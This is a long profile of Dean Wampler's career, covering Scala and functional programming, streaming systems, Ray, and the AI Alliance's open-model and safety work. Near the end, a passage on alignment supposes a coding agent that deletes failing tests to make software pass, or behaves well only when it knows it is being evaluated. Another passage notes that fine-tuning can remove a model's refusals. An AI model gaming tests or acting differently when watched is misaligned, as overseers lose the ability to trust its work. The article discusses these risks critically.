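# Dean Wampler's career, from Scala and streaming data to the AI Alliance

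## Physics, consulting and the Scala books

Dean Wampler is a software engineer who trained as a physicist. He works at IBM Research as Head of Technology for the AI Alliance, an association of companies, universities and other bodies that promotes open AI. IBM and Meta launched the alliance on 5 December 2023. Before IBM, he worked on machine learning and streaming data at Lightbend, Anyscale and Domino Data Lab, according to MLconf's conference biography, *Dean Wampler*. He also writes technical books for the publisher O'Reilly. Several teach the programming language Scala or functional programming, a style built on functions that do not change data outside themselves.

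### Deterministic functions and stochastic models

Programmers expect most functions to be deterministic, which means that the same input gives the same output every time. The sine of π/2 is always 1, so a programmer can write an automatic test for it that fails only if somebody breaks the code. The AI Alliance's *Testing Problems Caused by Generative AI Nondeterminism*, part of a guide that Wampler started, uses the example sin(π) = −1. The sine of π is actually 0, but it is still true that a function that neither reads nor writes data shared with other functions must return the same value for the same input.

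There are exceptions, and programmers know how to handle them. A function that fetches a customer's record can return a different result after another program updates the record. During a test, the programmer swaps in a fake database that always returns the same record, which makes the rest of the program predictable again. This works because the unpredictable parts are usually at the edge of the program.

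Generative AI models, which produce text, code or images, are stochastic, meaning that probabilities govern their output and the same input can give different outputs. A language model builds its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing among likely tokens with some randomness. People who ask it twice for a haiku about spring expect two different poems. In an application built around such a model, the randomness is in the central component, the one people wanted, so a test that replaced the model with a fake would leave out most of what needs testing. In *How Can We Test Enterprise AI Applications?*, Wampler admitted that he and most fellow enterprise developers did not know how to test such software, because they were used to more deterministic behaviour. His earlier books and talks describe the habits he had in mind.

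### From Object Mentor to Typesafe

Wampler earned his doctorate in physics at the University of Washington. When his first Scala book came out in 2009, he was a consultant, trainer and mentor at Object Mentor, according to O'Reilly's *About the Authors*. He advised clients on software design and on Agile methods, which develop software in short cycles. These methods included Extreme Programming (XP), which popularized test-driven development.

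He changed jobs often over the next few years. By February 2010 he had left Object Mentor and owned his own firm, Aspect Research Associates, according to InfoQ's *Dean Wampler on Programming Languages* (2010). Erlang Factory's *Dean Wampler* lists him as a software engineer at DRW Trading in Chicago that same year, although the page's heading still places him at Object Mentor. InfoQ's *Dean Wampler on the State of Scala* (2011) still carried the Aspect Research biography in January 2011. Speaker biographies lag behind job changes, so these dates are probably accurate to within a year.

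In 2012 he was Principal Consultant at Think Big Analytics, specialising in big data (Tech Mesh, *Dean Wampler, Big Dataist, O'Reilly Author*, 2012). By December 2013 he was consulting independently as Concurrent Thought and had founded the Chicago-Area Scala Enthusiasts, according to InfoQ's *Dean Wampler on Scalding, NoSQL, Scala, Functional Programming and Big Data* (2013). He then joined Typesafe (later Lightbend), the company behind Scala.

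### Functional programming: adding up prices

Wampler came to functional programming around 2006. In *How Functional Programming Changes Developer Practices*, a talk to an Agile conference, Wampler (2011) recalled that he had expected to pick up a few good ideas and otherwise remain an object-oriented developer, organising programs into objects that each bundle some data with the operations on it. He ended up using the functional style more than the object-oriented one.

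A small example shows the difference. Suppose a shop's program has to add up a list of prices, in cents. One way is to keep a running total in a variable and change it:

```scala
var total = 0
def addUp(prices: List[Int]): Unit =
  for p <- prices do total = total + p
```

Given prices of 400, 1000 and 600, this leaves 2000 in `total`. Running it again on the same list brings `total` to 4000. The result depends on what happened earlier, so a test has to reset the variable first, and any other code that changes `total` can invalidate the test.

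Running it in parallel is worse. Say `total` is 400 and two processors each pick up one of the remaining prices. Both read 400. One adds 1000 and writes 1400, then the other adds 600 and writes 1000 over it. The total should be 2000, and the mistake may appear only once in a thousand runs. Programmers can prevent this with locks that make one processor wait for the other, but locks are hard to get right. In his 2011 book for Java developers, Wampler called this kind of programming "the assembly language of concurrency".

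A pure function, one that changes nothing outside itself, avoids the shared variable:

```scala
def sum(prices: List[Int]): Int =
  prices.foldLeft(0)((subtotal, p) => subtotal + p)
```

`foldLeft` starts from 0 and applies the function in the brackets to the subtotal so far and each price in turn: 0 + 400 = 400, then 400 + 1000 = 1400, then 1400 + 600 = 2000. The test is a single line, `sum(List(400, 1000, 600)) == 2000`, and the result is the same no matter how often or in what order it runs.

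The work can now also be split safely. One processor can add 400 and 1000 while another takes 600, and a last step adds the two results. Strictly, this requires associativity as well as purity. Addition is associative, meaning (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), so the grouping does not matter. Wampler illustrated this by folding the list 1, 2, 3, 4 from the left and then from the right. Addition gives 10 both ways, but subtraction gives −10 from the left and −2 from the right. He also did not mind changing data inside a function. One of his examples updates a table as it goes, and he noted that this was local to the thread, so no other thread could interfere.

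### What Scala adds, and the books

Martin Odersky, who had worked on Java for years, created Scala to combine the two styles. The line with `foldLeft` uses both, because the list is an object, `foldLeft` is one of its operations, and that operation takes a function. Scala's object-oriented features also include traits, which are bundles of behaviour that a programmer can mix into a class. Scala runs on the Java Virtual Machine, the software that runs Java programs, so a company can keep its existing Java code.

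In 2011, Java had no way to pass a bare function. The programmer had to declare an interface and wrap the function in an object, and Wampler (2011), in *Become a Better Developer with Functional Programming*, called the result "Verbose, ugly and hard to follow". The talk also showed how a stricter use of types can prevent crashes. If a Java program looks up the capital of a country that is missing from its table, it gets back `null`, an empty value, and crashes at the next step. Functional programmers instead use an `Option` type, which holds either a value or nothing, so the programmer has to handle both cases.

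In *The Seductions of Scala*, a talk abstract from 2010, Wampler wrote that Scala had the potential to replace Java as the standard general-purpose language, but it has not done so.

Wampler wrote *Programming Scala* with Alex Payne, then Platform Lead at Twitter. Published in autumn 2009, it was the third book devoted to the language. According to O'Reilly's *Preface*, the two wrote for experienced developers who knew object-oriented programming well but might not know functional programming at all, and they wanted to show when each style suits a problem. In the second edition, about five years later, Wampler put the functional chapter ahead of the object-oriented ones. He wrote that it would be easy to treat Scala as a better Java and miss its most powerful tools. He also argued that data-heavy computing was Scala's killer application.

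The third edition of *Programming Scala*, from June 2021, covers Scala 3, a major revision of the language. In the book, Wampler describes it as the one on Scala he would want to read himself. He wants readers to learn why each feature exists as well as how to use it.

*Functional Programming for Java Developers* (July 2011) is much shorter, at about 90 pages, and doesn't require readers to switch languages. Wampler (2011) opens with the question he expected from readers: isn't object-oriented programming enough? His first argument is about concurrency. Programs increasingly had to run across many processors, and few developers were good at managing shared, changing data. He also argues that most programs are just data management problems, for which elaborate object models add code and slow programs down. Finally, he argues that functional code is simpler, more modular and quicker to change.

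The least obvious argument is about modularity. Each class exposes its own set of operations, so classes rarely fit together as the reusable parts that objects were supposed to be. Functional programmers instead reuse a few general operations: `map` transforms every element of a collection, `filter` drops some, and `fold` accumulates a result. In his 2011 talks, Wampler used ten lines of code to convert a list of email addresses to lower case, remove a spammer and group the rest by provider, then asked how much code a purpose-built `GroupedEmailAddresses` class would need.

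The main technical objection is that if nobody may modify a list, every change requires a new list, and copying a million entries to alter one seems wasteful. Wampler answered with structure sharing, which reuses most of the old data. To put an element at the front of a list, the program creates one new cell and points it at the old list, which is safe to share because nobody can change it. For larger tables, it stores the entries in a tree and copies only the nodes on the path from the root to the changed entry. With a million entries, that is about 20 nodes in a balanced binary tree, or four in a tree that branches 32 ways. A smaller drawback remains, because looking something up in a tree takes several steps instead of the one a plain array needs, and that matters for some numerical work.

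*Skimmer's Guide* (2013), a blog review, praised the book's breadth but found little depth and regretted that it didn't mention libraries such as Google Guava, which already offered Java programmers functional tools. Brian Goetz, Oracle's architect for the Java language, agreed with Wampler's general direction. A month after the book appeared, Willison (2011) quoted him as wanting to give Java developers "a gentle push towards a more functional style". Java 8 added a compact notation for functions in 2014.

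### Testing by example and by property

Test-driven development means writing a failing test first, then the code that passes it, then tidying the code. Suppose a shop wants to take 10 per cent off orders above 5000 cents. The programmer first writes a test that an order of two items, priced at 4000 and 2000 cents, comes to 5400 cents. The test fails because the discount doesn't exist yet. The programmer then writes just enough code to make it pass and tidies up, rerunning all the old tests to catch regressions, which are faults that a change introduces into code that used to work. In *Generative AI Should We Say Goodbye to Deterministic Testing*, Wampler draws the same loop but starts with the tidying, to prepare for the next feature. The AI Alliance guide treats the practice as a design discipline as much as a testing one, because a programmer who writes the test first has to decide what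 the code should do.

Functional programming changed how Wampler worked through this loop. In 2011 he said he tended to experiment first at an interactive prompt, as if working out a maths problem, and write the tests afterwards, though he acknowledged that others might disagree. He also moved from testing single examples towards property-based testing, which checks a general rule on many automatically generated inputs.

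The standard first example is reversing a list. Reverse [1, 2, 3] and you get [3, 2, 1]; reverse that and you are back where you started. The rule for any list `xs` is:

```scala
xs.reverse.reverse == xs
```

The programmer writes only this rule, and the testing library generates the lists. QuickCheck, a library for the functional language Haskell, tries 100 random lists by default and can be set to try 10,000, as its documentation on Hackage shows. The UMass lecture *Property-Based Testing* has the same test in Scala.

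Passing a hundred tests doesn't prove that `reverse` is correct, and most of the skill is in choosing which properties to test. A broken `reverse` that returned every list unchanged would satisfy the rule every time. To catch it, the programmer can also require that reversing two joined lists gives the reversed second list followed by the reversed first. The broken version fails on [1] and [2] because it returns [1, 2] instead of [2, 1]. If the programmer then requires that a one-element list reverses to itself, these two added rules leave only one possible function.

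In his own example from 2011, which involved money, Wampler imagined an extension to RSpec, a testing tool for the language Ruby. It would generate random pairs of amounts between −100 and 100 and check that a + b equals b + a to within 0.00001, a tolerance that allows for rounding. His slogan was "Test Driven Development becomes property verification", though he added that programmers would still write plenty of conventional tests. The method also relies on functions being deterministic. When a random input breaks the rule, the programmer reruns that input to find the fault, which is much harder if the function might give a different answer the second time.

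### Lessons from Scala, and a warning

In 2021 and 2022 Wampler gave a talk at several conferences about what the Scala community had learned. In *Lessons Learned from 15 Years of Scala in the Wild*, Wampler (2021) approved of Scala 3's clearer syntax and better types, but much of his advice was to write less code. He told teams not to carry the habits of large Java projects into Scala. One slide showed a complete program of about two dozen lines that indexes which words occur in which documents and how often. He asked whether code that short really needs dependency-injection frameworks, fancy mocking libraries or lots of design patterns. He also doubted that everything should have a static type, which the compiler checks before the program runs. His example was configuration files for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs on clusters of machines. Copying every detail of those files into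 Scala, he suggested, might not be worth it.

Wampler ended the talk with a warning about functional programming. Python, Go and Kotlin were growing, and none of them is particularly functional. One explanation he offered was that most developers find functional programming too hard or lack the motivation to learn it, while objects seem intuitive. The other was that the work had changed. He separated "applications", where developers write a lot of complicated logic themselves and functional languages are the best tool, from "services", where they mostly connect existing components with small amounts of code. He put data science and AI, done mostly in Python and R, among the services. As frameworks handle more of the hard problems, developers write less code, which he thought was good in itself but a threat to functional programming.

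He gave no figures for any of this, but later evidence fits what he said about Scala, at least. Even O'Reilly's admiring *Foreword* to the third edition of his book acknowledged that the language's growth might have levelled off. In March 2025, the Scala team conceded in *Evolving Scala* that the hype of the mid-2010s had passed and that the language was just outside the mainstream, but said its technical foundations were much better than ten years before. Functional programming techniques have fared better than Scala itself. Java has adopted function notation and pattern matching from functional programming, so its developers can use a good part of what Wampler taught in 2011 without switching languages.

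## Streaming data at Lightbend and Ray at Anyscale

Wampler moved into big data with *Programming Hive* (2012), which he wrote with Edward Capriolo and Jason Rutherglen. Hadoop was then the standard software for storing and processing more data than one machine could hold. Hive let analysts query that data in SQL, the usual language of databases, instead of writing a program for each question.

He continued to work on big data at Typesafe, and by August 2015 he led that work as an architect in the office of the chief technology officer, according to Scala By the Bay's speaker page. Typesafe renamed itself Lightbend in 2016, and that September *Data architectures for streaming applications* (Lorica, 2016) introduced him as the company's big data architect. By 2017 he was vice president of Fast Data Engineering, although Scale By the Bay's speaker page listed him as "VP of Rocket Surgery".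 "Fast data" meant data that programs process as it arrives. He led development of the Lightbend Fast Data Platform, which packaged open-source tools such as Spark, Flink, Kafka and Akka. He later led development of Cloudflow, a system for building and running applications with those tools.

He explained these tools in *Fast Data Architectures for Streaming Applications*, a free report that Lightbend and O'Reilly published in October 2016 and revised in late 2018.

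### Counting card payments

Batch processing stores data and works through it later, while stream processing computes on data continuously as it arrives. In *The Emergence of Streaming*, a chapter of the report, Wampler imagines a search engine that updates its index once an hour. Someone who searches for breaking news finds nothing, and the search engine loses that user to a rival that updates continuously.

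Suppose a bank wants to know how many card payments its customers make each minute. A batch job can count yesterday's payments overnight, when nearly all the records are in. A streaming job has to answer soon after each minute ends, while some records are still on their way:

| Payment | Customer pays at | Record arrives at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12:00:10 | 12:00:11 |
| B | 12:00:35 | 12:00:36 |
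| C | 12:00:50 | 12:01:02 |
| D | 12:01:15 | 12:01:16 |
| E | 12:00:20 | 12:04:30 |

Customers made four payments (A, B, C and E) in the minute starting at 12:00. A program that counts records as they arrive finds only two in that minute, because it counts C in the next minute and E, whose terminal had lost its connection, four minutes late. In *How Do You Analyze Infinite Data Sets?*, another chapter of the report, Wampler distinguishes event time, when something happened, from processing time, when a program handles the record. Processing time is easier to use, but accountants and fraud investigators need event time. Even event times are slightly unreliable, because the clocks on different machines never agree exactly.

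The program therefore has to decide when to stop waiting. A trigger is a rule for when to compute a result. If the bank sets one for the end of the minute, it gets a provisional count of two at 12:01:00. A watermark is a signal that all the records for a period have arrived. It is often an estimate, for instance that nothing arrives more than 30 seconds late. With that estimate, the program reports three at 12:01:30 and has to correct the count to four when E arrives at 12:04:30. A longer wait would mean fewer corrections but later results.

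The correction depends on how the count is used. On a dashboard, the program can replace the three with a four, but for a billing system it must withdraw the old figure and issue a new one, because accountants never alter an entry. Wampler's standard was that the streaming count should end up as accurate as one from a batch job run the next day.

### What Kafka stores

Kafka sits between the programs that produce data and the programs that use it. It stores records in topics, such as one for card payments, and divides each topic into partitions that can be on different machines. Each partition is a log, and Kafka adds each new record to the end with a number called its offset. Programs read the log independently, so a fraud detector may have read up to record 14 while a billing program is at 10 and a new reporting program is at 6.

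Wampler's *Streaming Data Microservices With Akka Streams and Kafka Streams* summarizes how Kafka differs from older messaging systems as "Logs, not queues!" Reading a message from a queue removes it, but Kafka keeps each record for a set period, so every program can read at its own pace and pick up where it stopped after a crash. Kafka also reduces the number of connections to maintain. If 10 programs each send data directly to 20 others, they need 200 links, but with Kafka in the middle they need only 30.

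### A cluster engine or a library

Spark and Flink are engines that process streaming data across a cluster of machines. The programmer submits a job, and the engine divides the data and the work among the machines. Akka Streams and Kafka Streams are libraries that a programmer builds into a microservice, a small program that does one job and that a team can run and update separately. Wampler's rule of thumb was to use Spark or Flink for massive scale and a library for everything else.

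The bank might use Spark to train a fraud model on a year of payments, especially if it already used Spark for other work. Spark began as a batch system, and its first streaming version ran small batches, grouped only by processing time. Flink began with streaming and handled late records better, so it would suit the count per minute if the volume were high. Wampler would choose Kafka Streams to filter out test payments or keep a total per customer, since it needs little extra management once Kafka is running. He chose Akka Streams for more general logic, such as a service that follows each card from active to blocked to replaced and raises alarms.

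A library can pass a result to the next step with an ordinary function call, which is faster than sending it through Kafka. Akka Streams also has back pressure, which slows the sender when the receiver can't keep up, before records pile up and get lost. But programmers have to divide the data among machines themselves, which Wampler warned would be hard.

Lightbend made Akka, so Wampler had a commercial reason to recommend it, but he acknowledged that Akka Streams lacked many of the features other engines had for handling late data. Some of his advice dated quickly. In the 2016 version of the chapter he recommended the Gearpump engine alongside Flink, but two years later he had dropped Gearpump.

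### Serving a model inside a stream

Model serving means running a trained machine-learning model on new data. In *What it takes to use machine learning in streaming data pipelines*, Wampler (2019) named three difficulties. Data scientists mostly work in Python and R, while production systems often run on Java. A stream has to be more reliable than a batch job. And the team has to replace the model from time to time without restarting the stream.

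His answer to the last was to treat new models as a second stream. Wampler (2018), in *What You Need to Know about Fast Data*, used the example of a company that wants to predict when its devices will fail:

1. The devices send measurements to a Kafka topic.
2. Spark reads them periodically and trains a model to recognise anomalies, which can take anything from seconds to days.
3. Spark writes the new model's parameters to a second topic, and also to long-term storage for restarts and audits.
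4. A microservice reads both topics. It switches to the new parameters when they arrive and scores each measurement within milliseconds.
5. The microservice writes probable anomalies to a third topic, and another service acts on them, for example by sending the device a patch.

If the network is too slow or the data centre might be unreachable, the company can send the parameters to the devices and run the model there.

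As a side effect of this design, a measurement's score depends on when model updates arrive. In the code from Wampler's talk, one object holds the current model, the model stream updates it, and the scoring code uses whichever model is there. If the network delays an update by a second, measurements that arrive in that second get the old model's score instead of the new one's, even though the data hasn't changed.

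### From Lightbend to Anyscale

Wampler still worked for Lightbend in May 2019. He then became head of developer relations at Anyscale, which the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica co-founded in 2019 to commercialise technology for running Python on many machines. Wampler probably moved late that year, since the copyright line on his 2018 slides included Lightbend, but the one on his slides for a 2019 briefing names only him. EuroPython's 2020 speaker page lists him in the new post.

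Developer relations meant persuading programmers to try Ray, Anyscale's main technology, and helping them use it. Wampler gave conference talks and wrote the O'Reilly report *What Is Ray?*. He wrote *Evaluating Ray for distributed Python computing and massive scalability* (2020) for the managers and team leads who choose a company's tools. Anyscale's later advertisement for a similar job, *Head of Developer Advocacy*, lists other duties he may have had, such as trying new features first and reporting problems to the engineers.

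### How Ray spreads functions over many machines

Moritz, Nishihara and colleagues built Ray at the University of California, Berkeley (*Ray*, 2017). They designed it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. This requires training a model, serving it, and running huge numbers of simulations, some lasting milliseconds and others much longer. Existing systems handled these jobs separately.

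In *The Ray API*, a chapter of *What Is Ray?*, Wampler explains that Ray builds on two things Python programmers already know: functions for work that needs no memory of earlier calls, and classes for work that does. The prices from the shop example, 400, 1000 and 600 cents, show how the functions work:

```python
import ray
ray.init()

@ray.remote
def total(prices):
    return sum(prices)

@ray.remote
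def add(a, b):
    return a + b

a = total.remote([400, 1000])
b = total.remote([600])
c = add.remote(a, b)
print(ray.get(c))   # 2000
```

The line `@ray.remote` lets Ray run the function as a task on any machine in the cluster. Calling `total.remote` immediately returns a future, a placeholder for a result that doesn't exist yet, so the two `total` tasks can run at the same time on different machines. Ray waits to run `add` until both results are ready, then passes it 1400 and 600. `ray.get` waits for the answer. The same pattern works for much larger tasks, such as hour-long simulations.

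Ray first tries to run a task on the machine that created it. If that machine is overloaded or lacks the right hardware, a global scheduler estimates how long the task would wait elsewhere, including the time to copy its data. The scheduler would choose a machine that already has the data and a two-second queue over an idle one that needs five seconds to copy the data. In a test by Moritz and colleagues, 100 machines ran more than 1.8 million tasks per second. The tasks were empty, so the figure measures Ray's overhead rather than useful work.

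If a machine fails, Ray can run the lost task again. This is safe only for pure functions, and Moritz and colleagues asked programmers to write tasks that way. Wampler had taught Java developers to write such functions in 2011.

Some work needs to keep data between calls, and Ray has actors for that. An actor is an object on one machine that handles calls one at a time. *Ray - Scalability from a Laptop to a Cluster* (Wampler, 2020) uses a counter as its example. An actor can also keep a running total. If the total is 400 and two programs add 1000 and 600 at the same moment, the actor finishes one addition before it starts the next, so the total always reaches 2000.

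Actors are harder to recover than tasks because Ray has to rebuild their state by repeating earlier calls. Saving that state at intervals cut the repeated calls in one test from 10,000 to 500.

### When the same input gives different results

Late data, failures and concurrency make programs less deterministic, and programmers had to deal with them long before generative AI. The bank's count at 12:01:30 was three because one terminal had lost its connection. If that terminal had stayed connected, the same payments would have produced a count of four.

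Crashes can change a count too. If the counting program adds a payment to its total and crashes before saving its place in Kafka's log, it reads the payment again after restarting and counts it twice. If it saves its place first and crashes before adding the payment, it misses the payment. Wampler's Akka Streams example uses this second order, called "at most once". To avoid both errors, a program can save the total and its place in a single step, so that either both are saved or neither is.

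Such crashes are rare on any given day, but streaming programs run for months or years. Wampler wrote in *Fast Data Architectures for Streaming Applications, 2nd Edition*, "If you run anything long enough, it will see every rare anomaly." A fault with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring each day has about a two-in-three chance of occurring at least once in three years, but only about a one-in-8,000 chance of occurring during a three-hour batch job.

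Concurrency changes the order of events. Ray's actor always reaches 2000, but the program that adds 1000 gets a total of 1400 if it goes first and 2000 if it goes second. Order can also affect sums, because computers round decimal fractions. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If a program adds results as they arrive from different machines, the last digits can change from run to run.

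Engineers can contain most of this. Kafka's log lets them replay the records that led to a fault, although it preserves order only within each partition. They can also run the payment counter on the five records in all 120 possible orders and check that the count for 12:00 always ends at four. This test needs a correct answer to check against, so it wouldn't work for a request for a haiku.

### Domino Data Lab, and Lightbend and Ray since

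By 6 November 2020 Wampler had moved to Domino Data Lab, where he worked on the company's platform for data scientists. He was still promoting Ray, and in a talk that day he called it "the new state-of-the-art for distributed computing" and showed how changing one import line could let a program that uses Python's standard tool for parallel work run on a cluster. Moritz and colleagues had been more modest, writing that Ray was no substitute for Spark in general data processing.

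In 2022 Lightbend replaced Akka's open-source licence with one that requires larger companies to pay for production use, and in 2024 it renamed itself Akka. Anyscale transferred Ray to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, in October 2025, but still sells services built on Ray. In March 2026 Anyscale (2026) announced that adoption of Ray was accelerating, but gave no supporting figures. Talk Python, a programming podcast, explained that tasks and actors are still the base of the system, with libraries for particular jobs on top.

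## IBM Research and the AI Alliance's trust and safety work

Wampler probably joined IBM Research in 2021 or 2022. He was at Domino Data Lab in November 2020. In the slides for the Scala talk he gave in 2021 and 2022, he introduced himself with a link to an IBM article on "accelerated discovery", the use of AI and large-scale computing to speed up science. By May 2023 he was Product Engineering Director for Accelerated Discovery, according to GOTO's speaker page.

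Wampler next became Engineering Director for watsonx Platform Engineering, according to The Org, a site that collects employment profiles. In that role he led the team that built watsonx.ai, IBM's platform for large language models and other AI models. He probably changed jobs between May 2023, when IBM announced watsonx, and that November, by which time he was describing his Accelerated Discovery job as one he had recently held.

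### Two talks from 2023

In January 2023 Wampler gave a talk on reinforcement learning with RLlib, a library built on Ray. By May he had expanded the talk to cover the training of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning* (Wampler, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in its abstract as "an essential tool used to develop ChatGPT".

A program that learns an Atari game can use the game's score as its reward, but answers to questions have no built-in score. In RLHF, people pick the better answer from each of many pairs. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. A common formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the answers' scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions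 fit people's choices. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

The weak point is that the reward model learns what people picked, which may not be what was best. If they tend to pick confident answers, it will give high scores to confident mistakes.

In November Wampler gave a talk on what scientists and software engineers could learn from each other. He had written simulations of nuclear and particle interactions before spending more than 30 years in software. He told scientists to keep their code and data under version control, automate their tests, and update the libraries they depend on, because old ones have security holes. Wampler (2023), in *Open Source*, offered engineers two lessons that he later applied to AI. Scientists have long shared data as well as code, because nobody can reproduce a result without the data. They are also used to results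 that vary, because no experiment is fully deterministic. He expected general-purpose software to become less deterministic too, largely because of AI.

### The Alliance and Wampler's posts in it

A month later, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance with more than 50 members, including AMD, Intel, Oracle, Sony, NASA and the physics laboratory CERN, according to AIwire's *The IBM-Meta AI Alliance Promotes Safe and Open AI Progress* (2023). OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were not among them. Serious Insights' *IBM and Meta Launch the AI Alliance* attributed the alliance's formation to those three companies' investment in proprietary AI. IBM and Meta both release models that anyone can download, so they had a commercial interest in promoting open AI models as well as a principled one.

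Anthony Annunziata of IBM led the creation of the alliance. He had earlier started IBM's platform for AI-accelerated science, according to The AI Conference's *Anthony Annunziata*. This was probably the platform Wampler worked on, which may explain how he came to the alliance.

Membership grew to about 80 organisations by February 2024, more than 140 by the end of that year and about 200 by 2026. The alliance now consists of two legal bodies, according to AI Alliance's *Leadership*: a charity that runs the open community, and a trade association that charges membership fees and works on policy and standards. Annunziata chairs the charity's board, which no longer includes anyone from Meta. Yann LeCun, the alliance's chief science advisor, is on the board but has left Meta to co-found the start-up AMI Labs.

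Wampler's first known title was IBM's Principal Technical Representative to the alliance, which he held when he spoke at The AI Conference in 2024. IBM has also listed him as Chief Technical Representative in its staff directory and as "AI Alliance Technology Strategy and Data and Evaluation Lead" in IBM Research's *People*. By 2026 he was Head of Technology, guiding the technical direction of the working groups and open-source projects.

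The alliance started with six focus areas: education and research, trust and safety, tools, hardware, open models and data, and policy. Wampler led trust and safety with Joe Spisak of Meta, according to the AI Alliance's *Trust & Safety Working Group*. His stated reason for the work was that companies and consumers would not widely adopt AI they could not trust.

### What "open" means for a model

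In February 2024 Wampler gave a talk in Chicago on why AI should follow the path of open-source software, and where the two differ. Anyone can read the source code of ordinary open-source software, build the program from it and check that the two match. For example, a developer who wants to know when a shop's program gives a discount can find the line that compares the order total with 5000 cents.

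Training a language model on a very large set of data produces its weights, billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. No single number corresponds to a rule a person could read. Wampler (2024), in *AI in the Open*, called the result a black box and wrote that companies offering an "open" model usually release the weights but rarely the training code and data. "Open" here usually means that there are no restrictions on use. People who download such a model have to rely on the builder's reputation and test its behaviour thoroughly before and after they adapt it.

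"Black box" is slightly too strong, because researchers who have the weights can watch the calculations inside a model as it answers and sometimes find the parts responsible for a behaviour. They can't do this through a company's website. But the research is slow and much less straightforward than reading source code.

Wampler gave several reasons for openness:

- Inspection. If the training data is public, a program can scan it for hate speech or copyrighted text, and others can check the code for security flaws.
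- Tuning. A company can train an existing model a little further on its own examples, which costs much less than starting from scratch. A small model tuned this way can be good enough for one job and much cheaper to run.
- Access. Companies can run the model on their own machines, and researchers can try new designs and safety methods. He asked whether people wanted a few entities to control AI.

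The first reason applies to very few models that companies call open. A developer who downloads only the weights can tune the model and run it privately, but can't search the training data. So Wampler's best safety argument supports releasing code and data much more than it supports releasing weights alone.

### Weights that nobody can take back

Suppose a company discovers a week after release that its model gives usable help with cyberattacks. If the model runs only on the company's servers, it can change the model for everyone that day. If people have downloaded the weights, the company can publish a safer version, but the old copies will still work.

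The safeguards are also easier to remove. Some are separate programs that filter requests and answers, and anyone who runs the model can leave them out. Others are behaviors the model learned in training, such as refusing dangerous requests. Wampler recommends adapting models by training them further, but a little further training on examples in which the model complies with such requests can remove many of the refusals. This mattered less in 2024, when open models were further behind the best closed ones. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only some months behind, so a dangerous ability in a closed model may soon appear in an open one, which nobody can withdraw.

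Supporters of open models reply that closed models are not secure either. The research that Spisak, Greco and colleagues collected for the alliance at the end of 2024 includes an image-based attack on Google's closed Gemini Advanced and methods for tricking models with long or automatically generated prompts. They also point out that outsiders can improve an open model. One group in their list reported making open models two to five times safer without loss of performance. They also cite work on tamper-resistant safeguards, in which researchers train a model against simulated attempts to remove its protections so that real attempts take more effort.

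These replies answer only part of the objection. A company that learns of a weakness in its closed model can fix it. People can use access to open weights to make a model safer or more dangerous. Spisak and colleagues write only that developers can reinforce open-weight models "in principle", and an attacker can try kinds of training that the defenders did not simulate. Wampler called for "appropriate safeguards" in his talk, but his slides don't explain how they would work on a model that strangers have already copied. The case for open weights is strong for a small model that answers questions about refunds, but it gets weaker as models become capable of serious harm.

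### Alignment as a list of requirements

Wampler's *Where Is AI Headed?*, a talk from the second half of 2024, covers four obstacles to generative AI: its randomness, alignment, regulation and cost. He considered alignment the hardest and defined it as "Assuring that the model or AI application works as intended". The output should be useful for the user's goals, secure, factually correct, and free of bias, objectionable speech and copyrighted material.

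The requirements depend on the application. Hallucinations, false statements that models make up, are acceptable in a short story but not in medical advice. A team can write down such requirements and test them one by one. Wampler took up that idea in another talk, *Can We Make Model Alignment a Software Engineering Process?*

Many safety researchers use "alignment" in a different sense, to mean that a capable system is pursuing the goals people intended. They worry that training may have given it other goals. For example, an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as running programs, might be asked to make a piece of software pass its tests. It can fix the fault or delete the failing test. If training rewards only passing, the agent may learn to delete tests. The same problem arises with the reward model in RLHF, where a system learns to satisfy the measure instead of the purpose behind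 it.

The phrase "works as intended" is broad enough to include this, but nearly everything on Wampler's list is a property of the output. An agent could produce polite, accurate and useful reports and still have deleted the tests. It might also behave well only when it recognises that somebody is evaluating it. Checking the output covers most of what can go wrong with a chatbot that only answers questions, but an agent with access to a company's systems also needs checks on its actions, including in situations it does not recognise as tests.

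### His 2024 forecasts, two years on

Wampler predicted that general-purpose generative models "will always hallucinate". Two years later, in 2026, they still do, but that is too short a time to show that they always will. A model that lacks the information to answer a question can also output "I don't know" instead of hallucinating.

He concluded that applications should not rely on the model alone. The simplest remedy he described was retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If a customer asks a shop how long she has to return a coat, the application searches the shop's documents for similar text and finds the returns policy. It sends the policy to the model with her question, and the model bases its answer on the policy instead of its training data. This also lets the application use private documents and facts newer than the model's training. RAG can still fail if the search finds last year's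 policy or the model misreads the current one.

He also described early agents. In the ReAct method, a model reasons about the next step, takes an action such as a search, reads the result and repeats. Another method uses the cycle "observe, orient, decide, act". Wampler expected more sophisticated approaches in about five years, but they came sooner. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the alliance had made deploying agents in businesses its stated purpose.

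Wampler listed coding assistants among the uses where hallucinations are unacceptable, and advised developers to leave facts, logic and planning to deterministic tools. Models now do much more of the reasoning and planning than he allowed for, but coding agents succeed partly because they use deterministic tools. If a model calls a function that doesn't exist, the compiler or a test usually exposes the mistake, and the agent can try again. Legal and medical advice often has no equivalent check, so his other suggestion, keeping a person involved, still matters most there.

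He was less accurate about energy, expecting AI to need less as chips and models improved. They did improve, but people used AI so much more that data centres' total electricity use rose.

### What members told the alliance

At the end of 2024 the trust and safety group published a survey of alliance members, with 110 responses. Wampler was one of eleven contributors, six of whom worked for IBM or Meta. Respondents mostly used generative AI for chatbots, coding assistants and summaries. OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama were the most popular.

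On average, respondents rated safety about 8 out of 10 as a concern for their applications. Their main motives were legal, followed by regulation and customer satisfaction. Most had the European Union's AI Act in mind as the relevant regulation, wherever they were based. Two-thirds had not seen a use case too risky to deploy, and the rest had seen one or did not say. Spisak and colleagues presented the two-thirds figure as running counter to many narratives.

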